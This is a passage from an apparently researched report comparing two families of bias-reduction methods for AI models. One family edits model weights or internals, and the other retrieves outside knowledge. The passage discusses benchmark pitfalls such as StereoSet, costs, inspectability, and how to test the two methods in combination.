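One of their examples shows a deeper problem with aiming for equal probabilities. For a StereoSet item about an Eritrean man, the original model gave 84 per cent to a sentence in which he takes food to a homeless shelter and 11 per cent to one in which he looks for a car to steal. KnowBias changed both to about 50 per cent. This improves the StereoSet score, which is best at an even split, even though the model is now more than four times as likely to choose the criminal stereotype.

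### Has anyone compared the two approaches?

No published study appears to have compared outside knowledge with these methods on the same multimodal model and the same bias test. The closest case is GRACE, which narrowed the accuracy gap between questions about men and questions about women. Standard corrections to skewed training data narrowed it by roughly as much, but in a different base model.

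Closer comparisons exist for text. In Ranjan and colleagues' *CatRAG* experiments, changing the word vectors reduced bias more than retrieving statements that counter stereotypes, and combining the two in the full system reduced it most.

Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed *DebiasRAG* to replace fine-tuning with retrieval. The system finds biased sentences related to a request, swaps the group words in them, and gives the model the results that are most relevant and least similar to the original sentences. They describe its performance as highly competitive with methods that train the model. The added text need not come from an outside source of facts. Swapping the groups in "women can't drive" produces a claim about men that is no better founded, so the comparison provides little evidence about knowledge graphs or encyclopedias.

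Scores from separate studies can't be used to compare these approaches. Even when studies all report MaxSkew on FairFace, the scores depend on the search phrases used, and a percentage reduction in MaxSkew can't be converted into one in Diff-Bias. The approaches can still be compared in other ways.

| | Changing the model | Adding outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Bias tests on multimodal systems | Many, covering CLIP, assistants and image generators | Few, and most do not isolate the effect of the knowledge |
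| Main costs | Labelled examples or training, and some loss of general ability | Building and checking a collection, and extra work for each request |
| Access needed | Weights or internal values | Often only the prompt |
| What a user can inspect | Test results, and sometimes the units that changed | The retrieved text or pictures |
| Adding a group | Usually new labelled examples or training | New documents, if reliable ones exist |
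| Adding a fact | Not possible with these methods | A new entry in the collection |

The evidence favours changing the model when the aim is to weaken a general association, such as the one between women and secretarial work. Researchers have measured this directly, with controls and several competing methods, and projection takes little computation once the directions have been found. Outside knowledge works better when a correct answer depends on a fact about a group. For example, adjusting CLIP's gender directions cannot give an image generator information about who took part in a particular historical event.

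Users benefit from being able to read a retrieved document, but reading it doesn't show them how it affected the answer. Neutral encyclopedia text changed the pronouns that models wrote for people in photographs, and Jung and Wang had to adjust the models' attention to counter this. A named unit can mislead similarly, as the random-unit control for DeBiasLens shows. In both cases, users learn more by testing the model with and without the change than by inspecting what changed.

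New groups are difficult for both approaches. FairLLaVA would need labels and more training, though KnowBias suggests that some corrections carry over to groups nobody targeted. A developer can add documents about a new group in minutes, but the groups that models portray worst are often those with the fewest entries in Wikipedia and Wikidata.

Developers could combine debiasing with external knowledge, but they would need to test the combination separately, because a model trained to ignore gender might also ignore a retrieved record that only men served in a certain regiment. The test should include questions whose correct answers differ between groups, and compare the original and debiased models, each with and without the relevant facts.
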